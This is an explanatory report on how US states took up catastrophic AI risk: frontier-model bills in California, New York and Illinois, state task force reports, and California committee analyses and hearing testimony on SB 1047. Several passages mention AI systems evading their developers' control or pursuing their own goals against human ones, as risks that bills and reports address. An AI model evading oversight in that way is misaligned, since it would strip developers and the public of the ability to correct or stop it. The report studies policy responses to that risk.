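# How catastrophic-risk arguments about AI entered, or failed to enter, US state policymaking

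## Frontier-model bills and how states make AI policy

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the risk that a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. The laws require the few companies that train the largest models to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. Congress had not legislated on the subject when the states did.

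Most states have no frontier-model law, though nearly all have debated AI. State legislators were passing AI laws well before 2024, on issues such as biased hiring software, faked videos of political candidates and public agencies' use of algorithms. Such issues still make up most of the AI agenda. Supporters of catastrophic-risk bills had to compete with them for legislators' attention and get their bills past the same committees and governors.

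### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and summarize a contract, unlike a program that only screens job applicants. The frontier moves as companies train better models, so legislators who want to regulate frontier models need a fixed test for which models count, and most have chosen the amount of computing used in training. During training, a company runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

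The usual threshold in state bills is 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, counted over the whole of training. The abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either a total number of operations or the number performed per second, and writers on AI policy sometimes confuse the two. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would take a little under four months.

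CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing went into notable models, listed three models above the threshold in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and companies have released newer models since.

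The amount of computing used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. A computing threshold spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford training runs on this scale. But better methods may give a smaller model the same abilities, an objection Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the first prominent frontier-model bill. Models trained with 10^26 operations may also turn out to be harmless while the frontier moves to 10^27. The three enacted laws add a $500 million annual revenue test, which narrows their reach to large companies.

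### Three routes to catastrophe

Sponsors of these bills have mainly worried about three kinds of event. A model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, for instance by supplying expertise they lack. It could carry out a cyberattack or another serious crime with little human direction. Or its developers or users could lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot reliably stop it.

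CSIS compared six state bills and found that all of them covered weapons and cyberattack or serious crime. Loss of control came later, first in California's SB 53 and then in a Massachusetts bill, Illinois's SB 315 and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act. The legal phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" concerns behavior and applies whether or not a machine is conscious. But the wording is easy to ridicule, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, which quotes it, described the worry as a model going "semi-sentient". The cyberattack risk became much less hypothetical in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

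The bills also set a minimum scale of harm. To meet the threshold in SB 53, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. That excludes nearly everything state legislators had previously meant by harm from AI, such as an AI system rejecting a job applicant or a chatbot encouraging a teenager toward suicide.

### The older agenda

VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024 and listed many of them under more than one topic. Government use of AI was the largest topic, with 296 bills, followed by private-sector use with 264. The count also included 169 bills that called for a study, task force or oversight body, 138 on "responsible use" (chiefly preventing algorithmic discrimination) and 94 on work and employment. Legislatures approved 142 of the 888 bills, or 16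 percent.

The laws that resulted look much the same. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, sorted 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did, accounted for 82 laws in 38 states. Automated decisions and discrimination accounted for 24 laws in 13 states, and data privacy for only five. The privacy figure understates the role of privacy law, because general consumer-privacy laws often include a right to opt out of automated decisions, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) note in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. Only 33 of the 276 laws placed specific obligations on those who develop or deploy AI.

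The best-known law of this older kind is the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. As enacted, it required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and insurance. A deployer is a business or agency that uses a system, such as an employer that buys hiring software. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) point out in *The State of State AI* that laws regulating particular uses assume the risk comes mostly from how people use a system and less from the technology itself. Frontier-model bills assume instead that the danger lies in what the model can do, whoever uses it, so they place obligations mainly on the developer.

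Legislators worried about discrimination can also point to people whom an employer or insurer has already treated unfairly, while those worried about an engineered pandemic have to rely on tests of models, expert judgment and forecasts. That makes the pandemic argument awkward to bring before a committee that usually hears from people who have already suffered the harm, though it does not make the argument wrong.

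### How many bills, and how few about frontier models

The number of state AI bills has grown quickly. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found fewer than 200 in 2023. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. By March 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) already listed 1,561 bills in 45 states for that year.

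Bill totals vary widely by tracker. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' tracker, which listed just over 800 bills in the same month, about half of MultiState's figure. Counts of enacted laws vary less. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 by July 1, 2026. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted at least one.

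Frontier-model bills are a small share of state AI legislation. Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, set aside bills that mention AI only in passing and concentrated on 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Frontier and foundation models made up 2.9 percent of these, or about six bills, compared with 14.6 percent for government use, 11.7 percent for automated decisions and 7.5 percent for task forces. Another 5.4 percent were listed separately under "AI safety". Even if all of those concerned catastrophe, which is unlikely, the two categories together would make up one bill in twelve on a list already weighted toward industry. Six bills are about half of one percent of MultiState's 1,208. That figure is rough because the two organizations used different criteria, but it is consistent with MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois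 Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), which describes such legislation as "only a handful of bills each session".

Bills on catastrophic model risks spread somewhat in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list them in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and several also contained child-safety provisions. As of Brennen's July review, only Illinois was about to enact a full frontier law. Over the same months, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and enacted 14 of them.

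Brennen also describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including a much-reduced Colorado act. The legislation that grew in volume was on chatbots, child safety, data centers and consumer protection, so the numbers do not support the conclusion that catastrophic risk pushed discrimination aside. Even the California bills that Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) summarize in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* deal largely with employers, health care, advertising and chatbots.

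### Where an argument can enter or drop out

Procedures differ from state to state, but the main steps are similar, and each tends to leave a document behind.

A task force is often the first step. Legislators who are unsure what to do about AI can set one up to study the subject, which is comparatively easy to agree on. Studies made up 36 of the 142 approved bills in VCU RISE's count. The task force's members decide which risks go into their report, but including a catastrophic risk may not lead to any action, and legislators can still learn of an omitted risk in some other way.

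A bill then needs a sponsor. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. The sponsor chooses which problem the bill is meant to solve and how to describe it, and can introduce a different bill after a defeat, as Wiener did with SB 53.

Legislative leaders send the bill to one or more committees. In California, staff write an analysis before the hearing that explains the bill's purpose and lists its supporters and opponents. This may be the only account of the argument that many legislators read. Witnesses testify at the hearing, and the committee votes. Many bills go no further, often without anyone voting them down. Among the 2025 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions, Gluck and colleagues found 19 that never moved past introduction and only five that advanced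 beyond one chamber.

Legislators can keep the catastrophic-risk argument for a bill while dropping requirements that follow from it. SB 53 was amended in July 2025 to require outside evaluation of models, but the final text did not include that requirement. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision known as the "kill switch", and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave it out. Catastrophic risk remained the stated concern in all of these cases.

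After a committee approves a bill, the full chamber votes, and then the other chamber repeats the process. Most states work in two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in the first year may return in the second, but Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold only one regular session every two years. Legislatures also differ in how many bills they pass; New York's considered 128 AI bills between 2019 and 2024 and approved three. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* describes the 2025 pattern as "a wide legislative funnel but a narrow enacted end". Because most AI bills fail whatever their topic, a bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators rejected its reasoning.

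Besides signing or vetoing a bill, New York's governor can sign it on condition that the legislature later changes it, through what are called chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers approved the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, which left six months for bargaining. City & State New York (2025) reported that she first proposed replacing the legislature's text with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53, and that legislative leaders then recovered some of what the proposal had removed.

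Legislators and agencies can still shape a law after it is signed. Colorado's legislators postponed enforcement of their act to June 30, 2026, and then scaled the act back. New York's amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so officials there will decide part of what the statute means in practice.

### Five degrees of uptake

To say that a state "took up" catastrophic risk can mean very different things. It helps to separate five degrees:

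1. Mention: someone names the risk in an official setting, such as a task force report or a hearing.
2. Reason: a sponsor, a committee analysis or the bill's own findings give the risk as grounds for legislating.
3. Definition: the text of the bill specifies what counts as the risk, as SB 53 does with its numbers of casualties and dollars.
4. Duty: the text requires someone to do something about the risk, such as publish a safety framework or report an incident.
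5. Enforcement: a state official uses the law against a company that has failed in its duty.

How fully a document addresses catastrophic risk is separate from how far it advances. SB 1047 contained both a definition of the risk and duties for developers, and it passed both chambers but never became law. A task force report can be official and final yet only mention the risk. Connecticut is harder to classify. In 2026 its legislators protected whistleblowers at frontier developers but did not require risk assessments or incident reports, so the duty concerns how a company treats its employees and only indirectly how it handles its models.

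Duties also vary in strictness. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* seems to overstate SB 53's standard in arguing that it "transforms abstract debates about AI safety into a duty of care". A duty of care ordinarily means an obligation to take reasonable precautions, whereas CSIS describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose basic due diligence measures. Brookings also grants that much of the law codifies what large companies already claim to do.

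There is less evidence about enforcement, the fifth degree, than about any of the others. Under the Illinois law, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million and each later one as much as $3 million, and only the state attorney general can seek these civil penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But a penalty written into a law is part of the duty, not enforcement. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force among the three, so New York and Illinois cannot yet have reached enforcement.

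### Timeline

Most of the exact dates come from the New York Law Journal (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- June 17, 2025: Newsom's expert group publishes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).
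- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition of later changes.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the amendments to the RAISE Act.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 in Illinois.
- January 1, 2027: the New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect.
- January 1, 2028: Illinois's requirement of independent audits begins.

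## What state task forces wrote about AI risk

State task forces have written a lot about biased software but very little about catastrophe. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up an AI task force and 18 of those task forces had published a report. None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals against human ones. About three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

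Most of these reports predate the first frontier-model law, and many of the task forces had a narrower assignment than listing the risks of AI. The omission of catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence of what task force members believed.

### The 18-report study

The researchers, most of them computer scientists at the University of Washington, searched Google for task forces. For each state they tried up to 64 combinations of words for a branch of government, for AI and for a committee, and checked the top ten results for each combination. They then looked for a report on each task force's website.

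The researchers used the AI Risk Repository to see which risks the state reports left out. The repository sorts more than 700 risks, taken from 65 research documents, into 24 categories. One researcher matched each risk in the state reports to these categories and consulted colleagues when unsure. A passing mention counted as much as a chapter, but it had to name a risk. For example, a warning that personal data might leak counted, but "Data privacy is important" did not.

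The table gives some of the results. The last column converts the percentages back into numbers of reports.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports | Reports out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% | 0 |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 57% | 16% | 3 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% | 2 |
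| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% | 1 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% | 11 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% | 8 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% | 9 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% | 9 |

The paper gives the figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 16 percent in its table but 13 percent in its text. No whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13 percent, since two would be 11 percent and three nearly 17. The table's figure is probably right, and it means three reports.

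Even a count of three may overstate the attention to catastrophe, because the category covers everything from hacking to mass killing. A report that discussed only criminals breaking into state computers could fall under it. The category on AI pursuing its own goals is the closest to loss of control, but developers could also lose control of a system that had only malfunctioned.

The reports also discussed benefits more fully than risks of any kind. The researchers scored each report from zero to two on how fully it discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. None of the reports mentioned any risks for agriculture.

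### How far the comparison holds

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is lopsided. The repository's compilers chose its 65 documents because they classify AI risks. Someone writing a taxonomy tries to include every risk, whereas a task force advising on chatbots in state offices has no reason to. The taxonomies would therefore probably mention most risks more often, whatever the task forces thought of those risks.

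But the difference in purpose does not explain the whole pattern. If it did, the state reports would have mentioned nearly every risk less often than the research documents did. Instead, they mentioned discrimination about as often and unequal performance across groups almost three times as often. Even among the state reports alone, nine discussed systems that work worse for some groups than for others, while none discussed AI pursuing its own goals.

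Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 18 state reports mentioned the risk. If each report had a 48 percent chance of mentioning it, as in the research documents, all 18 would omit it about once in 130,000 tries. That calculation assumes the reports are independent, but they are not fully independent because states read one another's work. The evidence for a gap on dangerous capabilities is much weaker. Two reports mentioned them, compared with the four or five expected at the research documents' rate, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

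The paper singles out categories using a lenient cutoff of 1.28 on a standard measure of how far each count departs from what one would expect if both sets of documents had the same mix of risks. The paper equates this cutoff with 90 percent confidence, but when differences in either direction count, the figure is nearer 80 percent. Across 24 categories, a cutoff that loose may flag a few by chance. The differences on AI's own goals and on mass harm are large enough that this hardly matters for them.

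A bigger problem is which reports are in the sample. Eleven of the 18 are from 2024, three are from 2023, and Vermont's is from 2020. Only Colorado's and Arkansas's are dated 2025, and the paper gives no year for Massachusetts's. The search in each state also stopped once it found a task force, so it could have missed a second one. California's entry is a 2023 report on the benefits and risks of generative AI, which followed an order by the governor. The sample leaves out the 2025 report on frontier models by Governor Newsom's expert group, and including it would have raised the count above zero.

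The paper also makes smaller errors. It sometimes writes "Alaska" when it means Arkansas, which attributes recommendations to a state that had no task force according to the paper's own map. It gives the length of the reports as 5 to 100 pages, but CT Mirror (2024) put Connecticut's at 255. The researchers may have left out appendices, in which case the counts could miss a risk that a witness raised in an appended presentation.

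Migineishvili and colleagues describe the neglected risks as "high-risk, low-likelihood scenarios", but their study does not measure likelihood. They mainly regret that the reports neglected concentrated power, the devaluation of human work and AI's energy use, and they do not call for more attention to catastrophe.

### Connecticut, New Jersey, Texas and Colorado

Connecticut's working group, set up in 2023, had to recommend how state government could use AI ethically and equitably. Its 21 members were computing and policy experts and the heads of state agencies. It held seven meetings and heard more than 20 speakers, some from abroad. Its recommendations centered on transparency and accountability and included a permanent advisory committee and an online "citizens AI academy".

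The academy reappeared in a bill two years later. A Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of the bill describes a Connecticut AI Academy that would offer online courses, along with a new working group that would report by February 2027. Task force recommendations can evidently last long enough to reach a bill, so it matters more which risks a task force considers.

New Jersey's task force reported to the governor in 2024. Migineishvili and colleagues counted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, including Microsoft and several startups, and 11 from universities. Only three represented civic groups, and one of those belonged to an organization tied to government. The paper does not classify the remaining two. The task force wrote urgently about adoption, warning that the longer the state waited to expand its use of generative AI, the harder this would become. As a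 safeguard, it told agencies to keep people actively involved wherever they used such tools.

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council went further toward regulating private companies. Its 2024 interim report proposed transparency standards for the private sector and mandatory risk assessments for "high-risk" AI deployed by public bodies or businesses. "High-risk" usually refers to decisions about individual people, as it does in Colorado's AI act, and not to mass casualties. But Migineishvili and colleagues complain that task forces often used the term without defining it.

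Colorado had the narrowest task of the four. Its legislature turned an existing task force on facial recognition into one on AI (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). According to BillSponsor's summary of the act, *Colorado House Bill 1468*, the new duties included recommending how to protect workers and disadvantaged communities from algorithmic discrimination, with numerical measures for detecting it. The task force also had to advise on facial recognition and on how the state could govern AI systems in general.

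The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met after the state had passed its AI act, and it became a forum for bargaining over that law. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists everyone who gave a presentation. The presenters included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and several smaller companies, along with trade associations, three state offices, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

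The recommendations all concern how to revise the act: what counts as a "consequential decision", which small businesses to exempt, and when companies must assess a system's impact. The 26 members could not agree on the hardest questions. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* says they formed two coalitions, one of public-interest groups and one of technology companies. Both were arguing about discrimination and the cost of preventing it, and neither had much to gain from raising another subject.

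### Washington's three reports

Washington is the most useful case because its task force lasted two years and reported three times, in December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026. Only the first report is in the 18-report sample. The task force's mandate stayed the same while California and New York passed frontier-model laws, so comparing the three reports gives some idea of how timing alone could affect what a task force wrote.

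That mandate was broad enough that a member could have discussed catastrophic misuse. The act that created the task force directed it to study bias, racial equity, civil liberties, privacy, training data and the use of AI in employment. The act also called for guidelines on testing the security of high-risk systems before their public release, and for a subcommittee on state security and cybersecurity. Washington's legislators knew about frontier models, since their findings mention the 2023 federal order that required developers of "certain highly capable models" to share safety test results with the government.

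Changlin Li, of a Seattle group called AI Safety Awareness, raised catastrophic risk during public comment at the first meeting in July 2024, according to The Center Square's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*. Li told members that researchers at leading AI companies thought superhuman AI might arrive as early as 2027. He asked the members to think about workforces becoming obsolete and about "potential catastrophic loss of life scenarios", and he objected that two years was too long to wait for recommendations.

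His warning about loss of life does not appear in the body of the first report. The *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), from the Attorney General's Office, discusses biased hiring and lending, opaque decisions, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, sexual images of children and AI's electricity use. Its one recommendation was to close a gap in the law on fabricated sexual images of children, which covered only identifiable children.

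The second report, the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025), mentions catastrophic risk in its account of what other governments were doing. It notes that California's new law requires developers to have safety protocols against "catastrophic risks", and it describes a US Senate bill under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Its passage on open models, which anyone can download and modify, warns that developers cannot prevent others from adapting them for harmful uses and lists national security among the policy challenges.

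None of the Washington task force's eight recommendations is about frontier models. One would require developers and deployers of high-risk AI to adopt a governance framework and publish how they manage risk, much as frontier laws require a safety framework. But "high-risk" again refers to particular uses of AI. *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026) singles out a 2026 bill in this area that would have required "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance. A second recommendation would have required developers to describe their training data, chiefly so that others could detect errors and bias. The task force's members were thus willing to put duties on developers, but to address problems such as discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

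How the task force divided its work may have mattered as much as its mandate. Eight subcommittees, most of them assigned to a sector, drafted the recommendations. The public safety subcommittee, which a police chief co-chaired, considered facial recognition, license plate readers and AI-written police reports. The cybersecurity subcommittee, which was merged with the one on government efficiency, worked on how public agencies should buy and use AI. The two subcommittees whose remits came closest to covering severe risks therefore spent their time on government's own use of AI. No subcommittee was clearly responsible for dangers that come from a general-purpose model regardless of who uses it.

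At its last meeting, on April 24, 2026, the task force adopted two more recommendations, one for a permanent advisory body and one for rules on companion chatbots. By then, California and New York had frontier-model laws that members who wanted one could copy.

The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) reports that the state's AI task force made 11 recommendations over two years and that the legislature had enacted four of them in whole or in part. Those four covered chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, police disclosure and fabricated images of child abuse. Yuki Ishizuka, who sat on the task force for the attorney general's office, said at a panel that bills had passed where the harm to consumers was clear, and that broader bills on governance or transparency were harder to connect to people being hurt (GeekWire, *As Washington state's AI task force winds down*, 2026). GeekWire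 also reports that the technology industry opposed the broad bills more heavily, which may be part of why they failed. A frontier-model bill would presumably have faced both obstacles.

### Mandate, membership and timing

A narrow mandate largely explains Colorado's silence on catastrophic risk, and probably Connecticut's. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 10 of the 18 reports listed improving government operations with AI as a goal, and 11 listed promoting economic growth. Fifteen also listed responsible governance, which is vague enough to include almost any risk.

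More recent mandates look similar. The Kansas Health Institute (2026), a research organization, compiled the terms of bills to create AI study bodies. Alaska's proposed task force would examine government operations, economic opportunities, ethics, privacy and the workforce. Hawaii's proposed council would concentrate on jobs. Guam has enacted its bill, and the body it creates will concentrate on a regulatory framework that includes public safety and cybersecurity. None of the three lists of topics explicitly includes frontier models or catastrophic harm, though Guam's is broad enough to cover them.

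Even if a task force ignored catastrophic risk because its mandate didn't mention it, that doesn't explain why the legislators who wrote the mandate left it out. Washington's task force also had room to address the subject and did not.

Membership is harder to assess. Washington's act reserved seats for particular interests, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists members by the group they represent. Retailers, hotels and restaurants, software companies, organized labor, the police, universities and community advocates each had at least one seat. No seat was reserved for people who study catastrophic risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology was among the outside groups that briefed the subcommittee on AI governance. It also presented in Colorado, and it employs Thakur, who co-wrote the 18-report study. Such groups mostly bring evidence about discrimination, privacy and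 consumer harm.

Some task force members likely knew about frontier models. Washington's task force included a senior Microsoft policy official and the head of the University of Washington's computer science school. Companies that build or sell large models may have been reluctant to propose new duties for themselves, but there is no direct evidence that they kept the subject out. Migineishvili and colleagues did no interviews, and they note that recordings of deliberations are not always public. Published reports show only what members agreed to include, so they are a poor guide to what members discussed and dropped.

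The older reports omit catastrophic risk partly because of when they were written. Vermont's task force finished in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and concluded that the state needed no new AI regulations. But timing doesn't explain every omission, since Li's comment and the research documents in the repository show that the arguments were available by 2024. In Washington, the passage of time seems to have affected what the task force mentioned but not what it recommended. Its first report didn't mention catastrophic risk, and its second did so only in a line in a survey of other states' laws, which is the weakest of the five degrees of uptake.

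Of the three explanations, the mandate probably mattered most, because in Washington it also determined who the members were and how they divided the work. A comparison with California's 2025 expert group can't isolate the mandate's effect, because that group also had different members and worked at a later date. A better test would be a task force with a general mandate and a few members who worked on catastrophic risk, but none of the bodies described here had that combination.

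It is unclear how much this omission affected legislation. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a finding by Parinandi and others that states with AI task forces were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI, which fits what happened in Washington. But frontier-model laws do not seem to have depended on task forces in the same way. New York has such a law but no report among the 18. Illinois has a report from its task force on generative AI. The Kansas Health Institute lists that task force's assigned topics as consumer data, schools, public services, civil rights, jobs, cybersecurity and state purchasing. The 2024 report contained nothing about AI pursuing its own goals, yet less than two years later Illinois had a law that covers loss of control.

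## Committee analyses and hearing testimony in California

Most state task forces left catastrophic risk out of their reports, but in June 2024 the staff of a California legislative committee mentioned human extinction on the first page of their analysis of SB 1047. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was more restrained. He talked mostly about specific disasters, the benefits of AI and the promises AI companies had already made.

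### The 2018 resolution

California's legislature took a position on catastrophic AI risk in 2018, when it endorsed 23 principles for developing AI responsibly through Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), by Assemblymember Kevin Kiley. AI researchers, economists, legal scholars and philosophers had drawn up the principles in January 2017 at a meeting at Asilomar, on the California coast. A concurrent resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and imposes no duties.

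The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, summarizes the principles. Most concern matters such as research culture, privacy, shared prosperity and human control. A final group, on longer-term issues, calls for recognizing that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential", and the staff added emphasis to those words.

The resolution is weak evidence of what legislators believed in 2018. A member who voted for it endorsed 23 principles at once, including privacy and shared prosperity, which few politicians would want to vote against. The resolution was more useful in 2024, when staff could present SB 1047 as consistent with a view the state already held.

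### Extinction in the SB 1047 analyses

The Senate staff addressed other concerns about AI before raising the risk of extinction. After ACR 215, they quoted a federal framework for managing AI risks, the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the principles of TechEquity, an advocacy group. These documents deal largely with discrimination, privacy and accountability. They then wrote that regulation was "especially urgent" because of the existential risks many people saw in unfettered AI development, and they quoted two open letters from 2023.

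The first letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The second came from the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that it helped write and promote the bill. The second letter stated in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The staff listed prominent signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

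Signatures on the letters show that well-informed people are worried, but not how a catastrophe would happen or how likely it is. The staff took the case for acting early from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that AI advances and spreads faster than governments can make policy, so regulation that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. This argument applies equally to cyberattacks and extinction, and legislators could accept it without accepting the letters' claims.

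The staff relied on the signatories again when they answered the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had written that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The staff replied that this contradicted what the industry's leaders had said in public, and quoted Hinton and Bengio in support of the bill. That is a good answer to the charge that nobody serious believes in the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. The analysis comes closer to evidence when it quotes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as saying it was "no longer obvious" that models more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

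Most opponents did not dispute the danger. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote of "very real risks" from small but malicious models and complained that the bill measured a model's risk by its size. The coalition also wanted California to wait for federal standards.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on June 18, was blunter. It begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who listed risks starting with deeper inequality and ending with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". In their own summary, the Assembly staff mentioned only the last of these and called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that risk.

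The Assembly staff copied most of their discussion of risk from the Senate's text, with credit, including the material on ACR 215 and both letters, so the two analyses are not independent judgments that extinction deserved attention. But the Assembly staff chose to keep the passage and added a new warning before it.

The extinction warning also matched the bill only loosely. SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or from serious crimes that a model commits autonomously; and other harms of similar gravity. The definition did not mention extinction, and the bill would have addressed loss of control only indirectly, by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down and to report some cases in which it acted on its own. When the staff tested the bill's wording, they used the much smaller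 example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree. They worried that one exemption might excuse the robot's maker, since the maker could have done the same with a knife.

By contrast, Wiener's own statement in the June 2024 analysis doesn't name any catastrophe. It mentions medicine, climate science and wildfire forecasting, the lessons of a decade of unchecked technology, and "guardrails" for the most powerful systems. The same statement appears in the April analysis, so Wiener had not toned it down in response to criticism that spring.

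In April, committee staff quoted the Center for AI Safety on extinction, and in June they quoted its Action Fund on the safety of Californians and national security. But staff choose which parts of a letter to print, so the sponsor may not have changed its argument.

### The June 2024 hearing

Each side had two witnesses with two minutes apiece, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June 18 hearing. Nobody who spoke on SB 1047 at that hearing used the word "extinction", though speakers may have used it at the bill's other hearings.

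Wiener said the bill had two purposes, and he discussed competition and innovation first. On safety, he said developers should look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk" of catastrophic harm. His examples were nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and damage above $500 million.

Ari Kagan, an AI startup founder speaking for the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, told members that AI might be able to wipe out the state's electric grid or cause another pandemic. He said that current models did not pose these risks but the next generation might, and that legislators should not wait for an AI Chernobyl. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of the youth group Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, spoke more about trust than disasters, arguing that a handful of companies were shaping her generation's future without its consent.

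The first opposing witness, whom the transcript does not name, was a scientist from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego. The witness described AI as linear algebra and said the government should punish harmful uses of it rather than restrict the underlying science. The witness admitted that the bill would not cover the company's current model, but said that the company might one day spend $100 million on training and that an arsonist could use its forecasts to pick a dry day. The bill might have covered such a case, because a wildfire can easily do more than $500 million in damage and the bill's last category of harm was open-ended. However, another provision excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible, as many weather forecasts are.

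Ronak Daylami of CalChamber objected to unclear rules, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for what others did with their models. Wiener replied that only the attorney general could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. The bill was broader than he described, because according to the June 2024 analysis, the attorney general could also seek remedies when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

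Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what the harm would be in waiting. Wiener answered by citing data privacy and social media, where lawmakers had waited until the damage was done. The comparison supports his point that legislatures tend to act late, but it is not evidence that frontier models are dangerous. Even so, it probably appealed to legislators who were still trying to regulate social media.

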